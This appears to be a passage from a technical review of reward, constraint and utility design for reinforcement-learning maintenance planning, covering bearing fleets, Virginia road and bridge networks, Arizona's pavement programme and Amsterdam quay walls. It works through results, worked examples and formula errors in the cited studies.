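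At a penalty of 1,000, the best policy under the training objective therefore makes repairs, while the best policy under the selection test lets everything fail. Over 1,500 episodes, a single saved copy that never made repairs would have won the selection test, even if other copies had learned to keep the bearings running.

Practitioners often discount rewards in training but not in evaluation. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a lower discount factor generally makes deep reinforcement learning more stable, even when the task involves no discounting. This mismatch does little harm in many tasks, but here it changes which policy is best.

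### The unexplained result at 10,000

At a penalty of 10,000 these explanations no longer work. Keeping all six bearings alive gives a lower cost, both undiscounted and discounted at either value of $\gamma$, so selecting the copy with the lowest cost should have favoured any that had learned to do so. Yet DQN lost 5.7 bearings on average and incurred a cost of 66,856, about 17,700 more than the planner. The reward does not explain this failure, because a perfect learner would have made repairs. PPO, with the same reward, lost only 1.2 bearings.

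Lee and colleagues list several other possible causes, including the scale of the rewards, the limits of the neural network and the exploration schedule. The published settings give some reason to suspect exploration. During training, DQN tries random actions, at first in every step and eventually in 5% of them. Six of the seven actions are repairs. If the random choices are evenly spread, each bearing is repaired by accident about once every 140 steps even at the end of training.

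These accidental repairs keep most bearings alive. The shortest-lived bearing has about a 1 in 40 chance of going 515 steps without one, so it still fails fairly often in an episode of 8,000 steps. For the longest-lived bearing, the chance is about 1 in 500 million. In training, an agent that chooses to do nothing would almost never see this bearing fail or come close to failing. The random actions stop in the final test, so all the bearings wear out.

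DQN's results at 10,000 fit this account. The mean cost and its spread match what would happen if two of the three runs never repaired anything and the third made 20 repairs, all to the shortest-lived bearing, while the other five failed. The agent would have seen that bearing fail most often. One could test this account by starting some training episodes with worn bearings or by pausing the random actions for long stretches. With only three runs per setting and no significance tests, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the published results can't show whether it is correct.

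### A tenfold penalty and a ban on inaction

Lee and colleagues tried two ways to reduce bearing failures. In the first, they multiplied the failure penalty by ten during training but not during evaluation. With DQN, all six bearings still failed at the four lower penalties. At the highest penalty, 10,000 (100,000 in training), 4.7 failed instead of 5.7. With PPO, the number of failures rose at some penalties and fell at others, mostly by less than the variation between runs.

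They conclude that scaling the penalty isn't enough to ensure reliability. But their test of DQN was weak, because they again chose the saved copy with the lowest cost at the original penalty of 5,000. If an agent trained with a penalty of 50,000 had learned to keep every bearing running, it would still have cost at least 49,000 at the original penalty. They would have rejected it in favor of any saved copy that never made repairs, which would have cost 37,534. Choosing the copy with the lowest cost at the amplified penalty would have been a fairer test.

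A larger penalty can also lose its effect inside the learning algorithm. In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents with a method that scores several attempts at the same task by dividing the differences in their rewards by the spread. If one attempt in eight ends in disaster, a huge penalty makes the spread huge too, so that attempt's score settles at about −2.6 however large the penalty becomes. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the negative rewards by 4 and by 8, most episodes with a hidden hazard still ended in a violation. The bearing DQN learns from unscaled costs, so it doesn't have this problem.

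The second measure, action masking, limits which actions the agent can choose. Whenever a working bearing had less than 25% of its life left, the agent had to repair something. DQN still lost five bearings at penalties of 100 and 500, and its cost at a penalty of 100 rose from 8,134 to 33,703.

The mask required a repair but left the choice of bearing open. The cost of 33,703 corresponds exactly to 853 repairs, all to the longest-lived bearing, while the other five failed. The timing also matches this count. As the five wore out one after another, at least one of them was below the 25% mark for 850 steps in total, and the surviving bearing later reached the mark three times. At every forced step, the agent apparently sent the crew to a bearing that mostly didn't need repair, which satisfied the mask while letting the others fail. A mask that allowed only repairs to bearings below 25% would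 have prevented this.

PPO did better with the mask. At a penalty of 5,000 it had no failures in three runs, but its cost of 58,846 implies about 450 repairs, compared with the planner's 49. At 10,000 it averaged 1.1 failures, about the same as without the mask, but its cost rose from 54,780 to 73,921.

### Adding the value of service

The cost formula adds a cost for every working bearing and gives no credit for what the bearing does. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) call the general problem an inaction trap, in which an agent that receives only penalties does best by doing nothing. When they trained a language model to prove theorems with a penalty for bad steps and no reward for a finished proof, its success rate fell to zero in all three runs. The bearing agent faces a similar problem, but doing nothing also leads to failure penalties, so whether it is the best policy depends on how large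 those penalties are.

To correct the formula, let each working bearing earn a value $v$ per step. The planner's schedule provides 47,951 working bearing-steps (48,000 minus one for each repair), while never repairing provides 7,534. Repairing is the better policy for the fleet when

$$49{,}176 - 47{,}951\,v \;<\; 7{,}534 + 6\,c_f - 7{,}534\,v , \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v > \frac{41{,}642 - 6\,c_f}{40{,}417} .$$

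| Failure penalty | Value per working bearing-step at which the preference reverses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.88 |
| 5,000 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | none needed |

With no failure penalty, the figure is 1.03. A bearing whose output is worth even slightly more than its running cost is therefore worth maintaining, whatever the penalty. Few operators would run a machine that didn't meet this condition, so for most real fleets, including the machine's output in the reward would eliminate the policy of letting everything fail. These figures compare two policies for the whole fleet, but the value at which maintenance becomes worthwhile differs between bearings. At a penalty of 5,000, it is about 0.05 for the longest-lived bearing and about 0.38 for the shortest-lived.

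Charging $v$ for every step that a bearing is out of service would have the same effect, because the episode has a fixed length. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* takes this approach. Its penalty on wear applies per unit of time, so a failed machine keeps incurring it until someone repairs the machine, whereas a failed bearing in the bearing study incurs no further penalty.

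Another common formulation does not allow a machine to be left broken. In *Leaf It to Renewal*, Koutas and Straub (2025) assume that a failed part is replaced immediately, at a higher cost than a planned replacement, and minimise the long-run cost per unit of time. Running costs are then nearly the same for every policy and can be left out of the comparison. The shortest-lived bearing would cost 25 per lifetime with planned repairs and at least 100 with failures, so planned repair would be the better choice at every penalty in the study.

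Lee and colleagues draw a narrower lesson, that planning and learning solved different problems because only the planner had to avoid failures. They stress that the difference was deliberate and that the planner's perfect record follows from its constraint. They write that a fair comparison would give both algorithms the same objective, for example by setting constrained learning against a planner with a finite penalty. They also question how far the results carry over to real fleets, since the study covers only six bearings from one dataset and one type of planner. The agents also knew each bearing's remaining life exactly, whereas an operator would have to estimate it from vibration readings.

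## Roads and bridges in Virginia: required condition standards as constraints

Counting the value of a working bearing would have made repairs worthwhile, but a road agency would struggle to put a yearly value on a mile of smooth pavement. It can usually say how much poor pavement it will accept. A constrained Markov decision process uses that figure directly as a limit, and the agent looks for the lowest-cost policy that keeps every service-level indicator within its limit.

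### Arizona's linear programme

Highway agencies treated condition standards as constraints long before deep reinforcement learning. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a model that chose maintenance policies for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. The state first applied it in 1980, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983). *20/30 Hindsight*, a later paper on the same system, describes the model's objective as keeping the network at specified standards at the lowest total cost.

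The method treats roads of the same type as interchangeable. Kulkarni later worked on a similar system for Alaska, which Johnson, Connor and Kulkarni, in *Organizational Implementation and Application of Alaska's Pavement Management System*, explain in more detail. The model doesn't choose an action for each road separately. It chooses $x(s,a)$, the share of all road segments that are in condition $s$ and receive action $a$. For a network in a steady state, with at most 5% of roads in poor condition, a problem of this kind is

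$$\min_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to}$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s', \qquad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) = 1, \qquad \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{poor}}\sum_a x(s,a) \le 0.05 .$$

The first condition keeps the share of roads in each state the same from this year to the next. The second makes the shares add up to 1, and the third is the standard. Every line is linear in $x$, so linear programming software can find the exact optimum. The solution may split the roads in one state between two actions, for example resurfacing 40% of the fair roads and leaving the rest, without specifying which roads belong in each group.

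Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved 14 million dollars in its first year, almost a third of Arizona's preservation budget. In Alaska, committees of managers chose the target conditions, and Johnson and colleagues point out that this choice committed the department to a particular budget. Reaching the targets in six years would have cost about 20% more than reaching them in ten, so the managers chose ten. The Alaskan model could also work in reverse, finding the best condition achievable on a fixed budget.

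In the early 1990s, engineers extended the approach to level-of-service maintenance, in which an agency picks a grade of service for each kind of highway element, mostly roadside ones. This version required importance weights to compare the elements, which reintroduced exchange rates between them.

### Ninety-six components

Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution*, used constraints on a network whose parts are not interchangeable. They modelled 85 pavement sections and 11 bridges in the Hampton Roads area of Virginia over 20 years. Each year, every component receives either reconstruction or one of nine combinations of work (none, minor or major repair) and inspection (none, rough or precise). These ten options per component give $10^{96}$ joint actions a year, far too many for exact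 methods.

Each component has its own neural network, which chooses actions using information about that component and the remaining budget. During training, another network uses information about the whole system to estimate future costs. No network receives the true condition of a road or bridge. The agents use a probability for each possible condition and update these probabilities after each inspection, so they must decide when better information is worth paying for.

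The model uses two indicators for pavement. The Critical Condition Index has a maximum of 100, and a road below 60 counts as deficient. The International Roughness Index measures how rough the ride is, in metres of vertical movement per kilometre, and a value above 2.2 counts as poor. For bridges, the model uses the deck's rating on the US inspection scale, where 4 or less counts as poor.

The yearly cost includes repairs, inspections, traffic delay and the risk of bridge failure. Delay from roadworks costs $21.89 per hour for a car and $29.65 for a truck. A failed bridge costs ten times its rebuilding cost at once and, unlike a failed bearing, continues to add a charge, equal to twice the rebuilding cost for every year it stays failed. Failures that cut off part of the network add further charges. In the model, a deck in the lowest condition has a 1% chance of failing each year, against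 0.1% for one in the best condition. The immediate failure charge alone therefore adds an expected yearly cost of 10% of the rebuilding cost for a bridge in the lowest condition, compared with 1% for one in the best.

Pavement has no such charge, and a road's yearly costs in this model come only from working on it or inspecting it. Saifullah and colleagues leave out the extra fuel and tyre wear that a rough surface causes. Without the standards, the cheapest plan would be to leave a road alone, at least until a charge based on its condition at the end of the 20 years began to matter. As in the bearing study, the cost formula gives no credit for service, but here the constraints make up for that.

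### A hard budget and six averages

The agents face one budget limit and six condition standards. The budget is 1.3 billion dollars for each five-year cycle, a hard constraint that no simulated future may break. Saifullah and colleagues add the cycle's spending so far to the state. If a proposed set of works would exceed the limit, the simulation doesn't carry it out and charges nothing for it. The agents can therefore learn to save money for later in a cycle.

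The six standards come from federal and Virginia rules and cap the share of roads or bridge decks in poor condition. In the model they are soft constraints, which have to hold only on average over the 20 years and all simulated futures. Saifullah and colleagues also relaxed the Virginia standard that no Interstate pavement should score below 35 on the condition index. They found that no policy could guarantee this under random deterioration, so they allowed 2% of the pavement to score below 35.

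A running total in the state would not be enough for these standards, because whether an average over all futures stays within its limit depends on futures other than the one the agent is in. Saifullah and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers instead. Let $g_{m,t}$ be the share in poor condition under standard $m$ in year $t$, $\bar g_m$ its expected 20-year average and $\alpha_m$ the limit. The constrained problem becomes

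$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] + \sum_{m=1}^{6} \lambda_m\,(\bar g_m - \alpha_m) .$$

Each $\lambda_m$ is a penalty weight that the algorithm sets during training. All six start at zero. The agents learn from the reward

$$r_t = -\Big(c_t + \sum_{m} \lambda_m\, g_{m,t}\Big),$$

apart from a constant scaling of the multipliers. The algorithm then compares the average with the limit and adjusts each weight:

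$$\lambda_m \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_m + \eta\,(\bar g_m - \alpha_m)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. The limit doesn't appear in the reward because it is a constant and would not change which policy is best. It affects the agents only through this update.

### A worked example

Suppose an agency has three maintenance plans and wants at most 10% of its roads to be poor.

| Plan | Cost (million dollars) | Roads in poor condition |
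|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 18% |
| Moderate | 120 | 9% |
| Intensive | 170 | 3% |

Let $\lambda$ be the penalty in millions of dollars per percentage point of poor roads, and let $\eta = 0.1$. In the first round $\lambda = 0$, so the learner picks the light plan. That plan exceeds the limit by 8 points, which raises $\lambda$ to 0.8. The light plan is still cheapest at this weight ($100 + 0.8 \times 18 = 114.4$, against 127.2 for the moderate plan), so $\lambda$ rises to 1.6 and then to 2.4. At 2.4 the light plan costs 143.2 and the moderate plan 141.6, so the learner switches to the moderate plan.

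The moderate plan is 1 point better than the limit, so $\lambda$ now falls by 0.1 a round. When $\lambda$ reaches 2.2, the light plan becomes cheapest again and $\lambda$ jumps to 3.0. The cycle then repeats, with eight rounds of the moderate plan for every round of the light one. Over a full cycle, exactly 10% of roads are poor on average and the mean cost is 117.8 million dollars.

The switch happens at $\lambda = 20/9 \approx 2.22$, which is the cost, in millions, of tightening the standard by one percentage point. If the agency lowered the limit from 10% to 9%, it would need the moderate plan every time, and the cost would rise from 117.8 to 120 million. With smaller steps, the multiplier would stay closer to this value. An agency can therefore use the multiplier to judge whether a standard is worth its cost. At a limit of 20%, the light plan would comply and the multiplier would stay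 at zero, because tightening the limit slightly would cost nothing. No plan meets a limit of 2%, so the multiplier would rise forever.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. The cheapest solution is a mixture of two plans, one of which breaks the standard badly. If training stopped when $\lambda$ was 2.2, the agency would get the light plan, with 18% of its roads in poor condition. Saifullah and colleagues update the policy and the multipliers together in small steps, which makes such jumps less abrupt, but the final policy can still violate a limit.

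### Costs and broken standards

Saifullah and colleagues compared their learned policy with two baselines. The first is a condition-based rule, with thresholds that they optimised for each type of component. The second approximates Virginia's decision rules for pavement. They lacked some of the data on surface damage and pavement strength that the state uses, and they had to design the bridge part themselves, so the second baseline's results are only a rough guide to the state's practice.

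*Deep reinforcement learning-driven life-cycle management of bridge and pavement systems* (Bhattacharya, Saifullah and Papakonstantinou, 2024) gives the results for a network that starts in its 2021 condition. Values in bold break a standard.

| Indicator | Limit | Learned policy | Condition-based rule | Virginia rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost (billion dollars) | – | 6.55 | 7.03 | 8.35 |
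| Interstates both deficient and rough | 5% | 1.34% | 1.61% | 3.39% |
| Interstates with a condition index below 35 | 2% | 1.50% | 0.68% | **3.80%** |
| Interstates and primary roads, deficient | 18% | 17.65% | 12.67% | 5.80% |
| Interstates and primary roads, rough | 15% | **15.40%** | 11.49% | **15.65%** |
| Secondary roads, deficient | 35% | 33.00% | 28.18% | **37.86%** |
| Bridges in poor condition | 10% | 8.33% | 8.79% | **15.85%** |

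The condition-based rule costs 7.3% more than the learned policy, and the Virginia rules cost 27% more. When the network starts in new condition, they cost 7.5% and 31% more. These costs include traffic delay, failure risk and the charge for final condition. The budget limits agency spending to 5.2 billion dollars over the 20 years, so at least a fifth of the learned policy's total cost is not agency spending.

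The learned policy breaks one standard, leaving an average of 15.40% of the main roads rough against a limit of 15%. The 95% margin is ±0.04 points, so simulation noise doesn't explain the excess. Bhattacharya and colleagues write that the policies "generally" meet their targets. The condition-based rule meets all six standards, so they can be met together, and the violation comes from the training. The multiplier for rough roads probably needed longer to rise, or training stopped at an unlucky moment, as in the worked example.

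Breaking the standard accounts for little of the saving. If the agency picked one of the two policies at random at the start, choosing the condition-based rule slightly more than one time in ten, it would meet all six standards on average. The expected cost would be 6.60 billion dollars, still 6% less than under the rule alone. This is not a practical way to manage roads, but it shows that correcting the average would cost at most about 50 million dollars.

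More of the saving probably comes from how closely the learned policy approaches the limits. It leaves 17.65% of the main roads deficient, just under the 18% allowed, while the condition-based rule leaves 12.67% and the Virginia rules 5.80%. This is expected, because once a standard is met, its multiplier gives the agents no reason to exceed it. An operator who wants better roads than the standard requires, and is willing to pay for them, has to build that preference into the cost or tighten the limit.

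The policy's priorities are otherwise sensible. The agents inspect and maintain the largest bridges most consistently, because the failure of one could disconnect the network. They work on Interstates more often than on primary roads, and on primary roads more often than on secondary ones. Bridges account for 68% of the costs in a sample run that starts from the 2021 condition and 79% in one that starts from new condition.

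### What a 20-year average can hide

With an average over 20 years, good years can offset bad ones. If a new network had no deficient main roads for ten years, 36% of them could be deficient for the next ten without breaking the 18% standard. The sample runs show a milder version of this. The shares stay within their limits for most of the period, but some exceed them towards the end, even though Saifullah and colleagues added the charge for final condition partly to prevent that.

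The training algorithm may contribute to the late violations. The constraint weights all years equally, but the update rule that Saifullah and colleagues publish for the agents discounts both penalties and costs by 3% a year. A rough road in the last year therefore counts only 56% as much as one in the first.

The average also covers many simulated futures, but the agency will experience only one. Bhattacharya and colleagues used 5,000 simulations for a second network, in Pennsylvania. If the Virginia results rest on the same number, the published margin of ±0.04 implies that the 20-year average for deficient main roads has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points across futures. With a mean of 17.65%, it would exceed 18% in roughly four futures out of ten.

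The average can also hide the poor condition of a single asset. The network has 12 Interstate sections, or 240 section-years over the period. If the sections were equally long, the 2% limit would let one of them spend nearly five years in the worst condition. Small bridges have even less protection because the standard counts deck area. A bridge under 0.4 miles long adds so little to the total, compared with bridges of more than 2 miles, that it could probably stay poor for all 20 years. The agents' incentive to repair it would then come from the failure charges and the charge for its final condition.

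The 30-bridge Pennsylvania network has the same problem on a smaller scale. Only three of its bridges are on Interstates, and the limit on their poor deck area is 5%. If their decks were the same size, one of the three could be poor for three years out of 20. The learned policy stays well within this limit, at 0.53%, and also meets the other two standards. The condition-based rule costs 6% more.

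A designer can write stricter constraints. A separate limit for every year would prevent good years from offsetting bad ones, although six standards over 20 years would need 120 multipliers. Alternatively, $g_{m,t}$ could be 1 in any year when the standard is not met and 0 otherwise, which would limit the expected number of bad years. To protect individual assets, the model's state could include how long each one has been in poor condition, and the constraint could limit that time.

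### An annual budget for 68,800 road segments

*Multi-Year Maintenance Planning for Large-Scale Infrastructure Systems* fixes the budget and tries to raise the level of service. The network has 68,800 pavement segments and a budget of 200 million dollars a year for 20 years. Each segment has a quality score of up to 10, and the goal is to maximize the average score across the network and planning period, weighted by segment size or importance.

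The method enforces the budget without a multiplier. A shared neural network estimates, for each segment, the long-term benefit per dollar of doing nothing, rehabilitating or rebuilding. Each year the method selects one action per segment, usually the one with the highest estimate. It then ranks the selected actions by benefit per dollar and funds them from the top until the money runs out. The remaining segments receive no work that year. The plan therefore can't exceed the budget in any year, whereas the Virginia standards hold only on average.

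The reward for treating a segment is

$$r = \frac{q_{\text{treated}} - q_{\text{untreated}}}{\text{cost per square metre}} ,$$

where $q$ is the quality score after the action, and doing nothing earns zero. Leaving aside a year's wear, rehabilitating a local road with a score of 7 adds 1.84 points for 20 dollars per square metre, a reward of 0.092 per dollar. Rebuilding a local road with a score of 2 adds 8 points for 150 dollars, a reward of 0.053. The same rehabilitation on a main road costs 40 dollars and earns only 0.046. A segment's weight cancels out of the formula, so the reward doesn't increase with the number of people who use the road. The network also learns from later rewards, which can change this order, but the immediate reward favours roads that are already fairly good and cheap to treat.

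The resulting plan matches this preference. It spends mostly on rehabilitation in the first ten years and moves part of the money to reconstruction later. Its average score over the 20 years is 5.62, compared with 5.46 for a linear programme that looks one year ahead and 5.50 for a hybrid of linear programming and a genetic algorithm. By the end its score is 5.86, compared with 5.58 and 5.68 for the other two. In the first four years, however, its average score is lower than either alternative's.

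A fourth strategy, which always treats the worst roads first, averages only 4.55 and ends at 4.00. In a year, $200 million can rebuild about 2% of the network's area or rehabilitate 8% to 17% of it, so a strategy that spends nearly everything on rebuilding lets the other roads decline.

The average score favors the learned plan but doesn't show how many roads are in very poor condition. Neither the reward nor the network goal sets a minimum for any segment or class of road, so a plan could raise the average while some roads stay bad for 20 years. To prevent this, an agency could reserve part of each year's budget for roads below a chosen score. This would probably lower the average somewhat, but much less than spending the whole budget on the worst roads first.

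## Maintenance with a nonlinear utility of cost and collapse risk

The Virginia standards apply to an average over many simulated futures, but the owner of a single old structure may want the learner to judge each simulated future separately. Van Remmerden and colleagues designed such a learner for Amsterdam's quay walls. One of these walls, dating from 1870, collapsed in September 2020, according to an early version of the work, *A Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Approach for Infrastructural Maintenance Planning* (van Remmerden, Kenter and colleagues, 2023). The journal version of January 2025 has the same results as the 2024 preprint.

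The method belongs to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a separate number for each objective after every step instead of a single reward. Here the two numbers are cost and collapse risk. A utility function then turns their totals into one score. If that function is a weighted sum, the agent could receive the weighted sum as its reward at every step, and ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough. The multi-objective approach is meant for nonlinear functions, such as a limit on total risk. *Evolutionary multi-objective multi-agent deep reinforcement learning for sustainable maintenance scheduling* (Ruiz-Rodríguez, Kubler and colleagues, 2025) applies multi-objective learning to maintenance in manufacturing.

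### A threshold may have no equivalent weight

Suppose an owner accepts a collapse risk of at most 10% over 50 years and has three plans to choose from. A cost of 1 is the price of replacing every component once.

| Plan | Cost | Collapse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.0 | 20% |
| Medium | 1.8 | 10% |
| Heavy | 2.0 | 1% |

The medium plan is the cheapest acceptable one, but no weighted sum with a penalty of $\lambda$ per percentage point of risk selects it. It beats the light plan only if $\lambda$ is above 0.08, and the heavy plan only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.022. One might advise the owner to pay the extra 0.2 for the heavy plan, but a designer who uses a weighted sum makes that decision without asking the owner.

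Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a step-by-step reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several objectives only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes the rule "reach a threshold on one objective, then maximise the other", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy reaches the threshold.

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. Any single policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward, so a designer may still find a reward whose best policy is the right one. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because learners in large problems rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

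### Averaging before or after

When chance affects the totals, it matters whether one averages before or after applying the utility function. van Remmerden and colleagues tested a threshold utility that gives a run with total cost $C$ and collapse risk $P$ the score

$$u(C,P) = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } P \le 10\% \\ 3(C+1) & \text{if } 10\% < P \le 20\% \\ 5(C+2) & \text{if } P > 20\% \end{cases}$$

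where lower is better. Imagine that plan A costs 1 and has a risk of 2% if the wood decays slowly and 16% if it decays quickly, with equal chances. Plan B costs 1.5 and keeps the risk at 9% in both cases.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with slow decay | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score with fast decay | 6 | 1.5 |
| Expected utility (average of the scores) | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Utility of the expectations (score at the average risk of 9%) | 1 | 1.5 |

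Plan B has the higher expected utility, but plan A scores higher when the utility function is applied to the expected values. Van Remmerden and colleagues use expected utility, arguing that the alternative would allow collapses in some runs as long as the structure is safe on average.

This argument is weaker than it looks. The simulation calculates the probability of collapse in each run from the components that failed, without simulating the collapse itself, and the owner's overall chance of collapse is the average of these probabilities. That chance is 9% under both plan A and plan B. An owner who cares only about money and whether the wall collapses should therefore choose plan A, which is cheaper, and an ordinary reward with a fixed failure penalty would lead to the same choice. Expected utility with a threshold suits an owner who must never let a wall reach such a dangerous condition,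 perhaps because of a safety rule.

One can also apply a utility function to each step. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares the options using an example in which three workers share three toxic tasks over 30 days. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 a day or 400 a month. With a daily utility, the workers stay on the tasks that match their skills, which, by the published doses, gives the most experienced worker about 525 a month. With a utility applied to each month's total, the workers rotate and stay near 400, but exceed 25 on some days. With a utility applied to the long-run average, the schedule protects two workers at the expense of the least experienced one.

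Mertens and colleagues conclude that some problems need risk limits over several timescales at once. Maintaining a quay wall may be one of them, since a 10% limit on collapse risk over 50 years would permit a 9% risk in a single year.

### What the agent has to remember

Under the threshold utility, the effect of a risky year depends on the other years. Two years with a 6% risk each make a total of 11.6%, which breaks the limit, while one such year does not. Suppose yearly charges $f_1$ and $f_2$ could reproduce this. The charges would have to add up to zero for two safe years, and also for one risky and one safe year in either order. But then

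$$f_1(6\%) + f_2(6\%) = \big[f_1(6\%) + f_2(0)\big] + \big[f_1(0) + f_2(6\%)\big] - \big[f_1(0) + f_2(0)\big] = 0 ,$$

so two risky years would cost nothing extra either.

Including the totals so far in the agent's state removes the difficulty. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) rewards each step with the change in utility, $u(R_t + r_t) - u(R_t)$, where $R_t$ is the total before step $t$. Over a run, the intermediate terms cancel, as the potentials do in reward shaping, so the rewards sum to the utility of the final total, up to a constant. An ordinary learner can then maximise the expected utility.

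In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) illustrate the value of this memory with an example. The first step adds 4 points to one of two objectives at random. The agent then chooses which objective gets another 4, and the utility is the lower of the two totals. An agent that has a record of the first result always scores 4, while one that doesn't averages 2. An agent that relies on this record must keep receiving its reward measurements after training ends.

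This is a serious obstacle for a quay wall. The owner knows how much money has been spent on the wall, but the accrued risk depends on which hidden components have failed. As van Remmerden and colleagues describe their method, the agent receives a running total of risk based on the true condition of the components, even in years without an inspection. In their simplest test, each failed component adds 5% to the year's risk, so the running total would reveal how many had failed. The maintenance rules in the comparison are not given this information and depend on paid inspections.

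Vamplew and Foale recommend training a model to estimate the rewards and using its estimates both during and after training. Adding the estimates only after training can lead to worse results. In a second example, an agent trained with true rewards scores 2 when it has to rely on estimates, while one trained with the estimates scores 3.

### The algorithm and its tests

The algorithm, MO-DCMAC, trains two neural networks. The actor chooses to leave, repair or replace each component, and whether to inspect the whole structure. Its inputs are the probabilities of each component's possible conditions, the year and the totals so far. The critic estimates the probability $Z(z_i)$ of each combination $z_i$ of remaining cost and remaining risk on an 11-by-11 grid. The algorithm adds each combination to the totals so far, applies the utility function and averages:

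$$u_t = \sum_i Z(z_i)\; u\big(R_t + \gamma^t z_i\big) .$$

The actor learns to prefer actions that improve this score. For risk, the totals add the logarithm of each year's chance of no collapse, because the sum is the logarithm of the chance of no collapse over the whole period.

The published settings may have weakened the threshold. The grid for the threshold utility ends at a log value of −0.1, which is a remaining risk of $1 - e^{-0.1} = 9.5\%$. Before any risk has accrued, the critic therefore can't represent a future that breaks the 10% limit, so the actor gets too little credit for preventing one.

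van Remmerden and colleagues tested three structures over 50 years of annual decisions. The simple asset has eight identical new components. The quay wall has nine wooden poles, three crossbeams and a floor, all of them already worn, and the larger wall has twice as many. One failed pole in a group of three adds a 1% collapse risk per year, two add 10% and three add 40%. Without an inspection, the agent can see only whether a component is in the best two or the worst three of five conditions.

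Besides the threshold utility, they tested one based on failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), which the city's asset managers use to assess maintenance plans. The managers score each objective from 1 to 5, or 10 for the worst class. The researchers smoothed these steps into

$$s(x) = 6\log_{10}\!\Big(1 + 10\,\frac{x}{x_{\max}}\Big),$$

added 4 when $x$ reaches $x_{\max}$, and multiplied the cost score by the risk score, with a minimum of 1 for each. The maximum is 4 for cost and 20% for risk.

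They ask whether it is worth doubling the cost to cut the collapse risk from 2% to 1%. Their two utility functions give opposite answers. When the cost rises from 1 to 2, the threshold score worsens from 1 to 2 because both risks are acceptable, but the FMECA score improves from 5.9 to 4.9.

### Results against maintenance rules

The best of the competing rules inspects the structure when enough components appear worn, then repairs or replaces them according to their condition. Each cell below gives the score, cost and collapse risk, averaged over 5,000 runs. Lower is better for all three.

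| Structure and utility | MO-DCMAC | Best rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simple asset, FMECA | 13.06 / 1.47 / 5.9% | 13.27 / 1.62 / 5.6% |
| Simple asset, threshold | 2.29 / 1.50 / 5.8% | 2.45 / 1.62 / 5.4% |
| Quay wall, FMECA | 5.07 / 1.03 / 1.5% | 5.57 / 1.49 / 1.0% |
| Quay wall, threshold | 1.13 / 0.93 / 2.8% | 1.51 / 1.48 / 1.0% |
| Larger wall, FMECA | 7.29 / 1.44 / 2.2% | 10.81 / 1.45 / 4.6% |
| Larger wall, threshold | 3.26 / 1.57 / 5.9% | 2.21 / 1.46 / 4.4% |

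MO-DCMAC scores better in five of the six tests, although its lead on the simple asset under FMECA is small enough to be due to chance. On the quay wall under the threshold utility, it costs 37% less than the rule. Part of this gap probably arises because the rule repairs components that are still in their second-best condition. Van Remmerden and colleagues tuned when the rule inspects, but not when it repairs. A rule that repaired later might also have saved money while staying under the limit.

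On the larger wall, the learned policy is worse than the rule in both cost and risk under the threshold utility. The utility doesn't favor the learned policy, since the rule scores better on it. Van Remmerden and colleagues report that training had not converged. They suspect that the threshold utility contributed, because it doesn't reward the agent for lowering a risk that is already acceptable, and that the network was too simple for so many interacting components.

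The average risk is below the 10% limit in every row of the table, but individual runs can exceed the limit. On the quay wall, the learned policy's average threshold score is 1.13, while the utility of its average cost and risk is 0.93. The difference comes from runs that exceeded the limit. Together with the published spread of the scores, it implies that roughly 3% to 4% of the learned policy's runs did so, compared with about 0.4% under the rule. For the larger wall, the same estimate gives about 18% for the learned policy and 12% for the rule.

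The threshold utility applies a finite penalty, so a large enough saving can still justify exceeding the limit. For a run that costs 1, exceeding the 10% limit adds 5 to the score, so a saving of 0.05 offsets a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of exceeding it. Van Remmerden and colleagues mention a constraint as an alternative.

Discounting can weaken the limit further. At $\gamma = 0.975$, a 15% risk in year 30 adds about 7% to the total and so appears acceptable. When van Remmerden and colleagues varied $\gamma$ on the simple asset, lower values led to policies with higher collapse risk.

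### Where a weighted sum might have been enough

On the simple asset, both utility functions led to almost the same policy, with costs of 1.47 and 1.50 and risks of 5.9% and 5.8%. Van Remmerden and colleagues think that such a simple structure leaves little room for different plans. A weighted sum with a sensible weight would probably have produced a similar policy.

On the quay wall, the threshold utility led to a cheaper and riskier policy than FMECA did. A weighted sum of cost and risk with different weights might have done the same, but the study didn't include a learner trained on one. Van Remmerden and colleagues left out single-objective learners because earlier work had found them unstable when their only reward is the utility at the end of a run. That finding doesn't rule out a learner that receives a weighted sum every year, or one that receives the yearly changes in utility that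 Kim and colleagues use. The results therefore don't show that the quay wall needed a special algorithm.

### Who chooses the utility function

Someone still has to supply the utility function, and mistakes in it can do as much damage as badly chosen weights. For example, the paper defines cost as a negative number and then uses that number in its printed threshold formula. If higher scores are better, the formula as printed gives a score of $5(0+2) = 10$ to a run with no maintenance and a collapse risk above 20%, and −1 to a safe run that costs 1. An agent trained on this formula would learn to neglect the wall. The error is probably confined to the text, because the published results fit only a positive cost.

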